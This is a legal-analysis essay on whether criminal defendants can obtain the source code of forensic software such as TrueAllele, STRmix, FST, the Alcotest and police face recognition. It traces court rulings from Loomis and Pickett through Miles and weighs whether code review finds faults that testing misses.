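A year later the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided *State v. Loomis* (2016), a challenge to a sentence. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges arising from a drive-by shooting. COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and his pre-sentence report included the scores. The judge cited them among other reasons for refusing probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis said he could not challenge the program's validity without knowing how it weighted its factors and which population it had compared him with.

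The Wisconsin court ruled that the defendant had enough information. He could check the 21 facts about his criminal history that went into COMPAS, see the scores it produced, and read a public guide by its maker, Northpointe. The court relied on a New York study of the program's accuracy while acknowledging that nobody had completed one for Wisconsin. It did not order disclosure, but it required future reports containing COMPAS scores to carry a written warning stating, among other things, that the maker was keeping the weights secret.

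Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) object in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that people who see only their own answers and score cannot tell whether the score reflects their own history or characteristics they share with a group. They are right, but *Loomis* is a weak guide to what a defendant may see before a trial. Loomis had admitted his guilt and was relying on a right to be sentenced on accurate information. A judge who has read the warning can also give the score less weight, as one consideration among several. Jurors would find it much harder to discount testimony that a DNA match is quintillions of times more probable than coincidence.

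### *Pickett* and the two-stage test

The evidence against Corey Pickett looked strong. In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City watched two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They chased the men and arrested them within a few blocks. Along Pickett's route, police found a revolver and a ski mask. Ordinary DNA analysis linked him to the mask, and TrueAllele then linked him to the revolver.

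The other evidence made no difference to the question on appeal. New Jersey courts had never ruled on TrueAllele, so the State had to establish at a *Frye* hearing that it was generally accepted science. The Appellate Division asked what the defence needed in order to contest that, and set out a procedure in two stages. Whoever wants to keep the information secret must first show good cause, for example that it is a trade secret. The burden then moves to the defendant, who must show a particularized need for it. The judge considers four things:

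1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering production, including how far expert testimony supports the request;
2. how specific the request is;
3. what could be done to protect the company's intellectual property, such as issuing a protective order;
4. anything else that is unusual about the case.

Nobody disputed that TrueAllele's code was a trade secret, so the decision depended on the four considerations. Pickett's expert, Nathaniel Adams, was a systems engineer who had already reviewed the code of two other DNA programs. He explained in a 24-page declaration how software engineers verify a program and which documents they need. A year earlier, the same court had vacated an order to disclose the algorithms of a ballistics imaging device because the defence in that case, unlike Pickett's, had put nothing concrete before the judge.

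Pickett named the version of the program used in his case and listed the bug reports, test records and design documents he wanted. Both sides agreed that a protective order should cover the trade secret but disagreed about its terms, and the New Jersey Attorney General conceded that disclosure would not harm the State's case. The case was unusual because the program's result was a likelihood ratio, which nobody can compare with a true value. The court held that Pickett had shown a particularized need and ordered disclosure under a protective order.

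The judges also cited problems found in other forensic software. New Jersey's Supreme Court had made a breathalyser manufacturer disclose its code, and reported in *State v. Chun* (2008) that reviewers had found significant errors. Reviewers of New York's Forensic Statistical Tool found that the program silently dropped some of the data from its calculation. The third example was weaker. The court wrote that analysts had discovered faults in STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, after its makers had to reveal the code, but acknowledged later in the opinion that testing had found the errors first. Two weeks after the ruling, STRmix (2021) complained that several briefs in the case had misdescribed its software.

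The opinion also shows how access can help the prosecution or the public. TrueAllele had not linked Pickett's co-defendant to any of the samples, and defendants in other states have used the program to try to clear themselves. A fault in the program could therefore favour a guilty person.

### Who had tested TrueAllele

The State's best answer to Pickett was that scientists had already validated the program. Cybergenetics, crime laboratories or both had conducted 36 validation studies since 2009, and seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The Appellate Division noted that Perlin was an author of six of the seven published papers and was acknowledged in the seventh for his professional guidance. Two computer scientists, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, told the court that 35 of the 36 studies involved law enforcement agencies or current or former employees of the company.

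None of this proves that the results were wrong. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose 2016 review the court relied on, considered it entirely proper for developers to evaluate their own methods, as long as unconnected scientists also evaluated them. Peer reviewers had accepted the seven papers, and many of the studies disclosed Perlin's interest. But nobody had checked whether the code implemented the published method. One of the groups supporting Pickett added that the version used in his case was newer than every study the State had cited, so those studies were only indirect evidence about it.

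Who wrote these studies mattered more because so many judges had relied on them. In *Foley*, the first decision on TrueAllele's admissibility, the Pennsylvania judges cited two published papers without mentioning that Perlin had helped write both. Other courts then cited *Foley*. By 2021 eighteen courts had refused to order an independent review of the code, and the New Jersey judges called the accumulated authority a "house of cards". Lawyers reasonably treat a long line of agreeing decisions as strong evidence of what the law is, but those decisions are much weaker evidence that a program works if the judges all relied on the same few papers and the same witness.

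### Is it enough to cross-examine the developer?

New York's highest court reached the opposite result on the same program a year later. John Wakefield's case, from Schenectady, concerned a man who had died in his own apartment. In *People v Wakefield*, DiFiore (2022) wrote for the majority that the trial judge had acted within his discretion when he found, after a *Frye* hearing, that TrueAllele's approach was generally accepted. Russell and Mann (2022) explain in *Disclosure of Software Source Code Not Required* that the defence never received the code. The court held that Wakefield was not entitled to it, either for that hearing or to confront the witnesses against him, according to a summary in the New York Appellate Digest (2022).

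The two states disagree partly about what a judge needs to know before finding general acceptance. The New Jersey court counted computer science among the fields in which TrueAllele had to be accepted, and thought no one could establish that acceptance until the code had been examined. The New York court upheld a finding of acceptance that did not rest on outside examination of the code.

The New Jersey and New York courts also faced different constitutional arguments. The New Jersey judges relied on the right to present a complete defence and left questions about the right to confront witnesses for the trial. That right was central in New York, where an intermediate court had reasoned in 2019 that TrueAllele's report was testimonial, meaning roughly that it was a statement made for use in a prosecution. A defendant has the right to cross-examine whoever makes such a statement. The court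 decided that Perlin had made this one, and he had been available for cross-examination.

The high court's majority thought cross-examining Perlin was sufficient because people play a real part in the process. An analyst chooses the settings and reviews the results. Cen and colleagues report that Judge Rivera, who agreed with the outcome, rejected this reasoning and pointed to Perlin's testimony that "TrueAllele does the work, we don't".

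Cross-examination works well for exposing a witness's bias, exaggeration or lack of qualifications. A lawyer can ask Perlin about his financial interest, or ask why an analyst assumed three contributors instead of two. But even an honest developer cannot admit to a coding error he does not know about, and the Appellate Division noted in *Pickett* that programmers are poor at finding mistakes in their own code. A lawyer who has not seen the code can ask whether it contains errors, but has no way to challenge the answer. Cross-examining the developer can therefore take the place of access when the dispute is about choices he knows he made, but it is a poor substitute when the dispute is about whether the program does what he believes it does.

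Judge Rivera suggested that a judge could let a future defendant see the code under a protective order. The New York Appellate Digest treats that as an open question in New York.

### How typical are these rulings?

*Pickett* is an exception. Courts have held admissibility hearings on TrueAllele in more than fifty criminal proceedings, and Cen and colleagues found 24 in which the two sides contested access to the source code. Judges declined to order disclosure in 21 of them.

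| Test for admitting scientific evidence | Disclosure not compelled | Disclosure compelled |
|---|---|---|
| *Frye*, state courts | 12 | 1 |
| *Harper*, Georgia's test, which resembles *Frye* | 4 | 0 |
| *Spencer*, Virginia's hybrid test | 2 | 1 |
| *Daubert*, state courts | 3 | 0 |
| *Daubert*, federal courts | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 3 |

The figures offer little support for the view that *Daubert* is more favourable to defendants, although four *Daubert* cases are too few to settle the question. The test might seem more favourable because judges consider whether a method can be tested and how often it goes wrong. In *State v. Simmer* (2019), however, the Nebraska Supreme Court applied *Daubert* and still decided that it could find TrueAllele reliable without independent testing of the source code.

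The three courts that ordered disclosure did so in *Pickett*, the federal case *Ellis* and the Virginia case *Watson*. All three decisions are among the more recent, and in each the defence could point to errors that outsiders had found by examining similar software. This may mean that judges are becoming more willing to order disclosure, but three cases are weak evidence of a trend.

The count covers only one program, so it doesn't show how judges treat other vendors. The 24 decisions are also not independent, since several of the courts relied on *Foley*. Some refusals may have resulted from weak requests. Chubbs lost partly because his expert did not explain how he would use the code, and rejecting a vague declaration does not necessarily mean rejecting the fair-trial argument.

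### From *Arteaga* to *Miles*

New Jersey's courts next had to apply *Pickett* to face recognition. In May 2022, the trial judge in Francisco Arteaga's robbery case refused his request for information about the face search, according to LexBlog's *eDiscovery Implications of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). The Appellate Division reversed that decision in 2023 (Mawla, *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga*). It held that Arteaga had shown a particularized need for all thirteen items he had requested, including the source code. His expert had explained in a detailed declaration why the defence needed them.

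The State had never argued that it could not obtain the vendor's material, and it did not ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Arteaga later took a plea deal, so his lawyers never got to use the material at trial.

Tybear Miles's lawyer copied the thirteen items word for word. Miles faced a murder charge over the shooting of Ahmad McPherson in Jersey City on 5 June 2021. A doorbell camera picked up the sound of two gunshots but did not film the shooting. A police informant who had not witnessed the shooting watched footage recorded two blocks away and recognised two men as "Fat Daddy" and "Parkz". An officer took Fat Daddy's profile picture from Instagram, ran it through a face recognition system and reported a "positive match" for Miles. The informant later identified a mug shot of Miles as Fat Daddy. Miles's sister and former girlfriend recognised him in pictures taken about ninety minutes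 before the shooting, but nobody identified him as the gunman.

The State gave the defence four pages of results, which appear to come from two searches. One listed ten candidates, with Miles in eighth place. The other listed five different pictures of Miles, followed by five pictures of other people. An officer might get such different results by using another photograph, editing the first one or changing the settings, but the New Jersey Supreme Court received no explanation for the difference. The State Police wrote that they had no record of a request connected with the case. The public defender's office told the court it was "very unclear" where the results had come from.

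In October 2024, according to the State of New Jersey's *Appellant's Supplemental Brief* (2025), the trial judge ordered the State to produce all thirteen items. The judge refused to reconsider that December. On 24 June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously upheld part of the order and reversed the rest. Justice Fasciale, who had also written *Pickett* as an appeals judge, wrote the opinion.

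### What Miles gets, and what he does not

The justices held that, on the facts of this case, the State must identify the tools it used and explain how it used them, but did not yet have to disclose proprietary information. They rejected the idea that *Arteaga* had created a checklist for every face recognition case. They did not rule on every item separately, so some entries in this table are inferred from their general descriptions.

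| Item requested | Result in *Miles* |
|---|---|
| 1. Software name, manufacturer, version and year | State must produce |
| 2. Source code | Refused for now |
| 3. Facial measurements the system uses, and their weights | Refused for now if proprietary |
| 4. Error rates and how the testers calculated them | State must produce key performance figures, including public documents on error rates |
| 5. Results in US government tests | State must produce |
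| 6. Original probe photograph | State must produce |
| 7. Edited copies and a list of the edits | State must produce |
| 8. The matched database photograph, with its rank or score | State had partly produced it |
| 9. Ranks or scores, and the scale they use | State must produce |
| 10. Candidate list | State had partly produced it |
| 11. Details of the database | State must produce information about the database |
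| 12. Analyst's report and notes | State must produce |
| 13. Analyst's name, training and qualifications | State must produce |

Prosecutors had disputed the second step of the fair-trial argument by calling the search only an investigative tool. Relevance is enough for discovery in New Jersey, so the state's Supreme Court did not need to decide that a search result is itself evidence of guilt. The court found three ways in which the information could be relevant.

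The defence might use it to undermine the identifications. As far as the record showed, police had used the software to obtain only Miles's mug shot, which they then showed the informant. The defence might also use it to criticise the investigation, by questioning officers about how they used the system and what they knew about its accuracy. And it might support a claim that somebody else was guilty, since one search had ranked other people above Miles.

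The last reason is weaker than it looks because the officer had searched with an Instagram picture of Fat Daddy, not of the gunman. If Fat Daddy is Miles, the people above him on the list are false matches with no connection to the crime, so they matter only if Fat Daddy might be someone else. The other two reasons do not depend on that possibility and would apply in many cases where a face search led police to a suspect.

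The trial judge had been wrong to order disclosure of the source code without taking either step required by *Pickett*. The judge had not asked the State to show that the information was proprietary, or Miles to show why he needed it. The justices declined to take those steps themselves. Unlike Arteaga, Miles had not offered an expert's declaration about the particular system, and his lawyer told the justices, "I don't know that the source code is totally relevant to me."

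The court reversed this part of the order "without prejudice", so Miles can ask again. If the State shows good cause for secrecy, he must establish a particularized need under the four considerations from *Pickett*. In practice he will probably need an expert to explain which proprietary item is needed to answer which question about this system, and why the information the State has already produced is not enough.

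Knapp (2026), in *New Jersey Supreme Court orders disclosure of police facial recognition use*, reports that civil liberties advocates called the decision a major step towards transparency. EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) describes it as requiring the State to disclose any use of the technology in a criminal investigation. This slightly overstates the holding, which concerns the facts of one case. But the justices added that this basic information will be the minimum for a fair trial in most cases, and a New Jersey prosecutor who wants to withhold it will now have to explain why a case is different.

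They left the trial judge to decide what to do if the State fails to produce what it owes. In *Chubbs* the trial judge responded to a refusal by excluding the software's results. Doing the same in *Miles* would not weaken the prosecution's case, because the prosecutors do not intend to use the face search at trial. An effective penalty would have to affect the identifications that came after the search, and the prosecutors would argue that the informant had already led them to Miles.

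### A need that only the secret could prove

Cen and colleagues call the defendant's position a "Catch-22". Judges will not order disclosure until the defendant shows a need for the material, but often the defendant could show that need only by using the material. For example, a miscode in TrueAllele would be a strong reason to inspect the code, but a defendant cannot point to one without first inspecting the code. The vendor can use its own experts and studies to argue that inspection is unnecessary.

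How serious this is depends on what judges mean by need. If a defendant has to prove that the program is faulty, hardly anyone will succeed, because the proof would require the code itself. But a defendant may only have to explain how an expert would examine the code and what kinds of fault that could reveal. An expert can do that without having seen the code, as Adams did in *Pickett*. Even the California court criticised Jamieson for failing to explain how he would use the code, not for failing to find an error in it. But it then accepted Perlin's assurance that the code was not needed, which a defence expert would have struggled to refute without access to the code.

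Pickett could also argue that DNA programs contain hidden faults, because a federal judge had ordered the disclosure of New York's program and reviewers had found a hidden fault in it. Cen and colleagues observe that he could not have made this argument without that earlier order. If every judge waited for such an example before ordering disclosure, no judge would order the first one.

*Miles* partly solves this circular problem by giving the defence the tool's name and version, the photographs, the scores and the analyst's notes without requiring it to show a particularized need. An expert can use these to find out whether anyone has tested that version, and to ask why Miles came eighth in one search and first in another. A good answer might end the matter, but a bad one, or none, could itself justify a request for proprietary material.

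The circular problem remains for information that exists only inside the company. If a vendor has measured its error rate on blurred or edited photographs but never published the results, Miles may have to show a need for figures he has not seen. He could argue that he needs them because they are unpublished, and a judge who follows *Pickett* might well agree. He would still have to find and pay an expert before any judge considered the request.

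Cen and colleagues suggest making such disputes less all-or-nothing. They argue that one kind of access can often substitute for another, so a judge should ask what the defendant is trying to find out and which combination of materials would be enough. This approach suits face recognition because source code may reveal little about a neural network, but an expert with a working copy could run the Instagram picture through it repeatedly, with and without edits, and see how the rankings change.

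*Miles* binds only New Jersey's courts and builds on the state's unusually generous discovery rules. In *Pickett*, the court said that New Jersey "errs on the side of disclosure" when weighing a defendant's rights against a company's intellectual property. In a state with narrower rules, a defendant may have to show a particularized need just to learn which program the police used.

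## Does reading source code find errors that testing misses?

The New Jersey judges who ordered disclosure in *Pickett* believed that reading the code of DNA software uncovers mistakes. Thirteen days later, the State asked them to reconsider. According to a summary by Cybergenetics, the maker of TrueAllele, the State argued that testing, not code reading, had exposed the known problems in the two programs the court had cited, STRmix and New York's Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). If that is true of software in general, defendants who can run a program and study its test results lose little when a judge refuses them the code.

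STRmix's developers have made the fullest argument for the State's view. In *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing*, Buckleton, Bright and colleagues (2022) examined how known faults in several DNA programs had come to light. They have a commercial interest in the answer. Three of the four authors work for the New Zealand research institute that developed STRmix with South Australia's forensic service, and the fourth works for that service. Buckleton testified in 2024 that the service receives 10% of STRmix's licence sales, or about a million US dollars a year, according to *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), a Superior Court of New Jersey ruling on the program's reliability in a murder case. Even so, Buckleton and colleagues think defendants should be allowed to read the code, under supervision and a promise of confidentiality, but doubt that reading it will find much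 without extensive testing.

They use "code review" to mean a formal reading by an independent expert, usually with limited time. The term does not include the reading that a program's developers do every day while writing it.

### The faults in STRmix

STRmix's developers publish a list of the miscodes found after release. It had 14 entries when Buckleton and colleagues wrote their paper.

| Who noticed the fault | During ordinary use | By parallel calculation |
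|---|---|---|
| Users | 2 | 3 |
| STRmix's own team | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 3 | 11 |

In a parallel calculation, someone works out a program's intermediate results separately and compares them with the program's own. Buckleton testified in *Caneiro* that a criminologist, Steven Myers, had found three miscodes by reproducing every step of STRmix's calculations for particular samples in Microsoft Excel. This is a much more thorough check than running samples through a program and seeing whether the answers look sensible. It requires detailed knowledge of the method, but not necessarily the source code.

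No independent code review or court case found any of the 14 errors. The list had grown to 15 by the time of the *Caneiro* hearing, according to a brief by the Monmouth County Prosecutor (2025), and Buckleton testified that code reviewers had still found none of them.

The most disputed of these faults was found in Australia. In December 2014 Queensland Health, which was using STRmix for casework, noticed that the program gave slightly different likelihood ratios for the same person and sample in an ordinary run and a database search. The fault was rare, but more likely when an analyst overestimated how many people had contributed to the sample. STRmix's developers had unintentionally encouraged overestimates by wrongly suggesting that it was safer to guess too high than too low. They released a corrected version within two weeks.

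The correction slightly changed the likelihood ratio in 23 Queensland cases, and new statements went out. In another 37 cases the reported figure stayed the same, partly because Australian laboratories report any ratio above 100 billion as 100 billion. According to STRmix's published reply, the American Civil Liberties Union later told the *Pickett* court that independent researchers had analysed STRmix and found errors that created false results in 60 Queensland cases. That figure matches the total of changed and unchanged cases, so most of those results were not false. A customer also found the error, not a researcher examining the code.

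Buckleton and colleagues do not think a code reviewer could have found this fault, but they also think testing would probably have missed it, because the effect was small and intermittent. An observant user noticed that two numbers that should have matched did not, and by then the program was already producing evidence. Finding a fault in use is therefore a poor substitute for finding it beforehand, at least for the people whose cases were handled before anyone noticed it.

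### A fault that outsiders could not see

EuroForMix is a DNA program whose source code anyone can download. Some of its developers and some of STRmix's ran both programs on the same laboratory-made mixtures, whose contributors they knew. For one contributor to a four-person mixture, STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of about 60 quintillion. EuroForMix gave about 0.02, meaning the evidence was some 56 times more probable if this person had not contributed.

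The researchers then compared the programs one location at a time. DNA programs calculate a likelihood ratio at each of several locations on the DNA, called loci, and multiply the ratios together. The programs disagreed most at a locus called SE33, where a person looking at the chart could easily pick out this contributor's DNA. An expert could therefore work out what answer the statistical model should have produced, and EuroForMix's answer was wrong by a factor of about 90 million.

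A point that mattered in *Pickett* was the court's statement that a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with. Buckleton and colleagues accept this only in a limited sense. An expert may not know the right figure for a whole crime-scene sample, but can sometimes work it out for one simple part of the sample. To do so, the expert needs the program's results for each locus as well as the final number.

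EuroForMix's main developer, Øyvind Bleka, found the cause. The program kept an index of which genetic variants could produce a false signal at a neighbouring position. It always added a dummy entry to stand for variants missing from the sample, even at loci where every known variant was present. The corrected version adds the entry only where it is needed.

Buckleton and colleagues, who build DNA software for a living, knew that the result was wrong and which part of the code to look at, but they could not see the mistake. They needed Bleka to write out the faulty and corrected steps in plain language. A defence expert who has a whole program to read and no known anomaly to explain would probably do worse.

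When the researchers reran 13 four-person mixtures on the version that corrected the fault, the likelihood ratio changed by a factor of more than a thousand for 9 of 52 true contributors and in 718 of 3,198 comparisons with people who had not contributed. Testing eventually found the fault, but an earlier round of testing had missed it. Buckleton and colleagues think that proper testing before release would have caught it, and assume that the developers either skipped the relevant four-person tests or did not look at the results closely enough.

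The simplest possible test, a clean sample from one person, revealed two faults in Lab Retriever, another open-source DNA program. One made the program use 5% whenever the probability that a piece of DNA had gone missing was below 5%. Apparently nobody had spotted this by reading the code, although it was public.

These two programs count against the expectation that published code gets checked. Few people understand DNA software, and they have little reason to spend weeks reading someone else's program unpaid. Errors can also go unnoticed in more widely used software. In 1988, programmers identified a weakness in how Kerberos, a widely used security program, generated secret keys. They added a replacement to the code the following year but never connected it. Because the code was public and the problem supposedly solved, everyone assumed that it worked, and nobody noticed the mistake until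 1995. A defence expert has a client and a fee, so the record of open-source software may understate what a paid reader would find.

For each of the 18 faults in STRmix, Lab Retriever and EuroForMix, somebody noticed an odd result, and then somebody examined a small section of code to find the cause. Buckleton and colleagues fairly count these as discoveries by testing or use, but the developers could diagnose the faults because they had the code. A defence expert with only an executable could notice the odd result but would have to ask the vendor to explain it.

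### The undisclosed rule in New York's program

New York City's medical examiner used FST in more than 1,300 cases between 2011 and 2017, according to *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022). The program contained a function that removed a locus from the calculation if the variants found there had a combined frequency of at least 0.97 in any of four population groups. Almost anybody's DNA would fit such a locus, so it provides little evidence of who contributed. But the program did not alert the user when it removed a locus, and neither the published description nor the validation materials mentioned the rule.

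A court order gave defence analysts access to the code, including Nathaniel Adams, who was later Pickett's expert. They reran some samples from the laboratory's validation study and got a different likelihood ratio for one called "pen B". They traced the discrepancy through the code and found the function.

Leaving out a locus has the same effect as giving it a likelihood ratio of 1, because multiplying by 1 changes nothing. Adams calculated that the three missing loci should have had ratios of 0.53, 3.13 and 1.33. Together they should have contributed:

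0.53 × 3.13 × 1.33 ≈ 2.2

The program multiplied by 1 instead, so its final figure was too low by a factor of about 2.2, which favoured the suspect. But if it had dropped only the first locus, where the evidence pointed slightly away from the suspect, the final figure would have been too high by a factor of about 1.9 (1 ÷ 0.53).

Cen and colleagues write that an audit of the source code revealed the function, while the State told the *Pickett* court that testing had. The analysts noticed the discrepancy by running the program and explained it by reading the code, so each account is incomplete. Buckleton and colleagues credit testing but accept that someone reading the code could also have found the function. The programmers had named it "CheckFrequencyForRemoval" and described its purpose in a comment rather than trying to hide it inside the code, but outsiders could not see the code until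 a court ordered its release.

How much the function matters is harder to settle. The Appellate Division of the New Jersey courts wrote in *Pickett* that the review had shown FST to be unreliable and that the program "had to be eliminated". Cen and colleagues say the function was later shown to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. Buckleton and colleagues disagree that it systematically helps the prosecution. They cite two studies:

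- In a study by Jeanna Matthews and others, as Buckleton and colleagues read its graphs, the function tended to lower the ratio for people who had contributed and raise it for people who had not. They call this undesirable but think the effect was small.
- A study by Gasston and others found that dropping a locus tended to favour the suspect when the chart showed six peaks there, and the prosecution when it showed five. It usually favoured suspects with rare variants and often worked against those with common ones.

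Neither study came from a neutral party. Adams co-wrote the first, and Buckleton and Bright co-wrote the second. But the studies agree more than the argument in court suggests. Both imply that the function helped some suspects and harmed others, so "overestimates guilt" is too simple a description.

Buckleton and colleagues' conclusion is little reassurance to an innocent suspect, though. By their own reading of the first study, the function tended to raise the ratio for people who had not contributed to a sample, and those people need a low one. The function also understated the evidence against the guilty, which does not help an innocent suspect. A small increase would rarely change a verdict by itself, and pen B is no evidence that one did.

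The omission from the validation materials may matter more than the size of the effect. A judge or opposing expert who relied on those materials had an inaccurate picture of how the program worked and no way to know it was inaccurate.

### What the breath-test review found

The best evidence that reading code can find errors comes from a different kind of device, a breath-testing machine called the Alcotest. Twenty people accused of drunk driving challenged it in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008). A retired judge heard four months of testimony and concluded that the machine was reliable, subject to some changes. Its maker, Draeger, had refused to provide the source code, so he had to rely on "black box" tests, which check the machine's readings against samples of known strength. The justices saw considerable force in the argument that a machine that always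 gives the right answer needs no further explanation. But when Draeger joined the case, they sent the case back so that two independent testing organisations could examine the code.

The examination found a fault in how the program stored readings. Each breath gives two readings, one from an infrared sensor and one from a fuel cell. If the results of the first two breaths differ too much, the driver provides a third, which makes six readings, but the program had reserved space for only four. As a result, it altered the second fuel-cell reading, and if that reading should have decided the result, the machine reported the next lowest one instead. A driver whose lowest valid reading was 0.079 and whose next lowest was 0.081 could have received a result of 0.08, the usual legal limit, instead of 0.07.

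Draeger's own expert, Bruce Geller, identified the fault, and Draeger's programmer admitted introducing it. It probably would not have come to light then without the court-ordered review. The court estimated that as many as 5% of drivers might ordinarily need to give a third breath sample. Black-box tests would probably miss the fault, because a solution of known strength gives steady readings and seldom triggers a third sample.

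The justices found the Alcotest reliable despite the fault that reading its source code had exposed. The machine printed all six readings correctly, so they ordered the State to recalculate the result from them in every pending case with three breaths. They also ordered that Draeger's software be corrected.

The same review missed an undisclosed rule of the kind that code reading is supposed to reveal. The program adjusted some fuel-cell readings upwards to compensate for the cell's ageing. Neither independent reviewer recognised this, and the court learned of it only when Draeger's programmer mentioned it near the end of his testimony. The justices decided that the adjustment was scientifically sound.

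The reviewers also reported many problems that turned out not to matter. The defence's expert said the code contained thousands of programming errors. The justices found that only the storage fault could produce a wrong result, and treated most of the other complaints as matters of style or theory. Schneier's *Software Problems with a Breath Alcohol Detector* reproduces a summary of the findings of Base One Technologies, the defence's reviewer. One complaint was that the machine gave the first infrared reading more weight, because it averaged the first two readings, then averaged the result with the third, and so on. In fact, this method gives the last reading the most weight. After three readings, the last counts for half of the result and each of the first two for a quarter. The court approved of this weighting because the end of a breath contains the deepest air from the lungs and best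 reflects the alcohol in the blood.

Buckleton and colleagues discuss five examples from other industries, but *Chun* is not among them. They say people discovered all five through testing or use. Two of the five nevertheless help to explain why ordinary tests can miss a fault:

- Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to switch on their emissions controls only when they detected a laboratory test. The cars passed those tests while producing up to 40 times as much pollution on the road. A researcher's tests exposed the difference, and another team later found the responsible code.
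- The Therac-25, a radiation machine, massively overdosed six people between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatally. One of its faults appeared only if the operator changed the settings within the first eight seconds. A physicist and an operator managed to reproduce the conditions after extensive testing, but by then the machine had already overdosed patients.

There is no evidence that any DNA software recognises when somebody is testing it. The Therac-25 is a more useful comparison, because its fault depended on an unusual sequence of events that nobody had thought to test. But it also supports Buckleton and colleagues' argument that errors are hard to find by reading code. They print a simplified version of the faulty steps and challenge the reader to find the mistake, which is very hard even in a dozen or so lines.

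### How much reading has anyone done?

If some faults can be found only by reading the code, and hardly anyone has read it, those faults will be missing from a list of known faults. A lack of discoveries by code reviewers is therefore informative only if reviewers have had a proper chance to make them.

Suppose independent reviewers account for 1% of all the hours spent looking for faults in STRmix, and an hour of reading code is as productive as an hour of testing. The chance that reviewers would find none of the 14 faults is then 0.99^14, or about 87%. If reviewers account for 10% of the hours, the chance is about 23%. It would therefore be unsurprising for reviewers to find none of the faults, even if reading and testing were equally good at finding them.

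Nobody has published figures comparing the amount of testing with the amount of source code review, but testing has clearly been far more extensive. The Monmouth County Prosecutor reported that 89 laboratory systems were using STRmix by November 2024, each after its own validation. Buckleton testified that his team had run more than nine billion comparisons with people who had not contributed to a sample, and had published over 100 million of them. He knew of no case in which STRmix had produced a strong false match. This is good evidence against the error defendants fear most, a strong match to someone who did not contribute, but weaker evidence about whether the program overstates the likelihood ratio for a real contributor.

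The *Caneiro* ruling gives a rare description of what independent reviewers do. Adams had three days with the code of one version of STRmix in November 2022. He wanted to build a working copy to watch the code run, but could not, partly because he lacked a licence file. The judge, Marc Lemieux, criticised him for not asking STRmix's developers for more help and gave his opinions minimal weight.

A second defence expert, Paul Martin, ran into similar trouble, contacted the developers and got it fixed. He looked at two versions and thought both were professionally written. He noticed the older one lacked a safeguard against numbers too large for the space allotted to them, though he did not show that this had ever caused a wrong result. He said he had not been "bug hunting". The defence had hired him to assess the general quality of the code, and he had read only parts of it in detail.

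Lemieux observed that the software experts called a comprehensive review essential but had not completed one, and he admitted the STRmix evidence. His criticism of the defence's case is fair, but it also means that *Caneiro* was not much of a test of code reading. Three days of reading code without a working program, and a skim by somebody who was not looking for faults, were unlikely to find an error like the one in EuroForMix.

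Confidentiality makes the record harder to interpret. *Declaration of Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews* (2021) states that Adams had examined STRmix's code before, under protective orders in federal cases. In *Caneiro* he implied that he had seen serious flaws then but said he was not free to describe them. Lemieux reasonably held this against him, since a judge cannot rely on a flaw that nobody will identify. But if reviewers have to keep their findings secret, the public list may omit errors that they found by reading the code.

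Even less is known about TrueAllele. Murphy (2024) wrote that its source code had been shown to only one other person. By then, judges had ordered disclosure in *Pickett*, *Ellis* and *Watson*. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele® Source Code*, a list of court rulings through February 2026, records protective orders in *Pickett* and *Watson* but no findings from any review. No published review appears to have found a fault in TrueAllele or cleared it.

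Without a review, each side has argued from general principles. Heimdahl and Matthews (2020), whom Ellis's lawyer had hired, called access to the code essential for determining whether TrueAllele works as its maker claims. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reported their estimate that software contains an average of six flaws per thousand lines. At that rate, TrueAllele's 170,000 lines would contain about a thousand flaws, but the estimate does not show how many of them could change a likelihood ratio. In *Chun*, a reviewer claimed to have found thousands of errors, but only one could change a result. Lemieux noted that Heimdahl had relied on newspaper reports for his claims about past errors in forensic software, and that cross-examination had shown his summaries to be inaccurate.

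Perlin's company, Cybergenetics, responds in a declaration it published that TrueAllele has been through more than forty validation studies, none of which needed the source code. This shows that scientists can measure how the program performs without reading its code, but not whether reading it would reveal errors, because none of the studies involved checking the code for them.

In March 2026, a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, upheld the use of TrueAllele in *US v. Anderson*. It rejected the defendant's argument that he should have had the source code, because independent testing was enough. The National Law Review reports that five unaffiliated DNA programs had produced a ratio similar to TrueAllele's. This is stronger evidence than another study by the developer would have been, because programmers who work separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. Agreement among six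 programs therefore makes a serious coding error in that result improbable. A comparison of just two programs had exposed the fault in EuroForMix.

However, the agreement is reassuring only about that sample. A different mixture might reveal a fault that this one did not. Similar programs may also share a mistaken assumption, in which case they would all be wrong.

### When the code works but the method is wrong

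A program can depart from its published method by accident or by design. The faults in EuroForMix and the Alcotest were accidental. FST's function worked as its programmers intended, but they had left it out of the published description. A reader can in principle find both kinds of departure by comparing the code with the description. Deliberate ones may be easier to find because a deliberate rule often has a name and a comment.

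A program can also carry out its designers' method perfectly and still give a misleading answer, because the method is unsound or unsuited to the sample. NASA's software for measuring atmospheric ozone left out readings that were far from what scientists expected, so it failed to report a large loss of ozone over Antarctica, which a British team found with ground instruments in 1985. Buckleton and colleagues point out that the software was working as intended. Someone reading the code could have found the rule that discarded the readings, but would have needed to know more about the atmosphere than the designers did to recognize it as a mistake.

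DNA software has the same problem. Abebe and colleagues mention a prominent 2016 case in which two leading programs reached different conclusions about the same sample. An expert could have read both programs, found no coding errors in either, and still not known which conclusion to believe, because that depended on which model better described samples of that kind. Abebe and colleagues also cite a review that identified more than 20 factors affecting how these programs perform, including the number of contributors, the amount and condition of the DNA, and whether any contributors are related. No laboratory can test every combination, and an expert cannot tell from the code alone how often the program errs on any of them.

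Abebe and colleagues say that reading code without running the program may reveal little about its accuracy. Lacambra (2018) points out that an expert with a working copy can test the program on samples like the one in the case.

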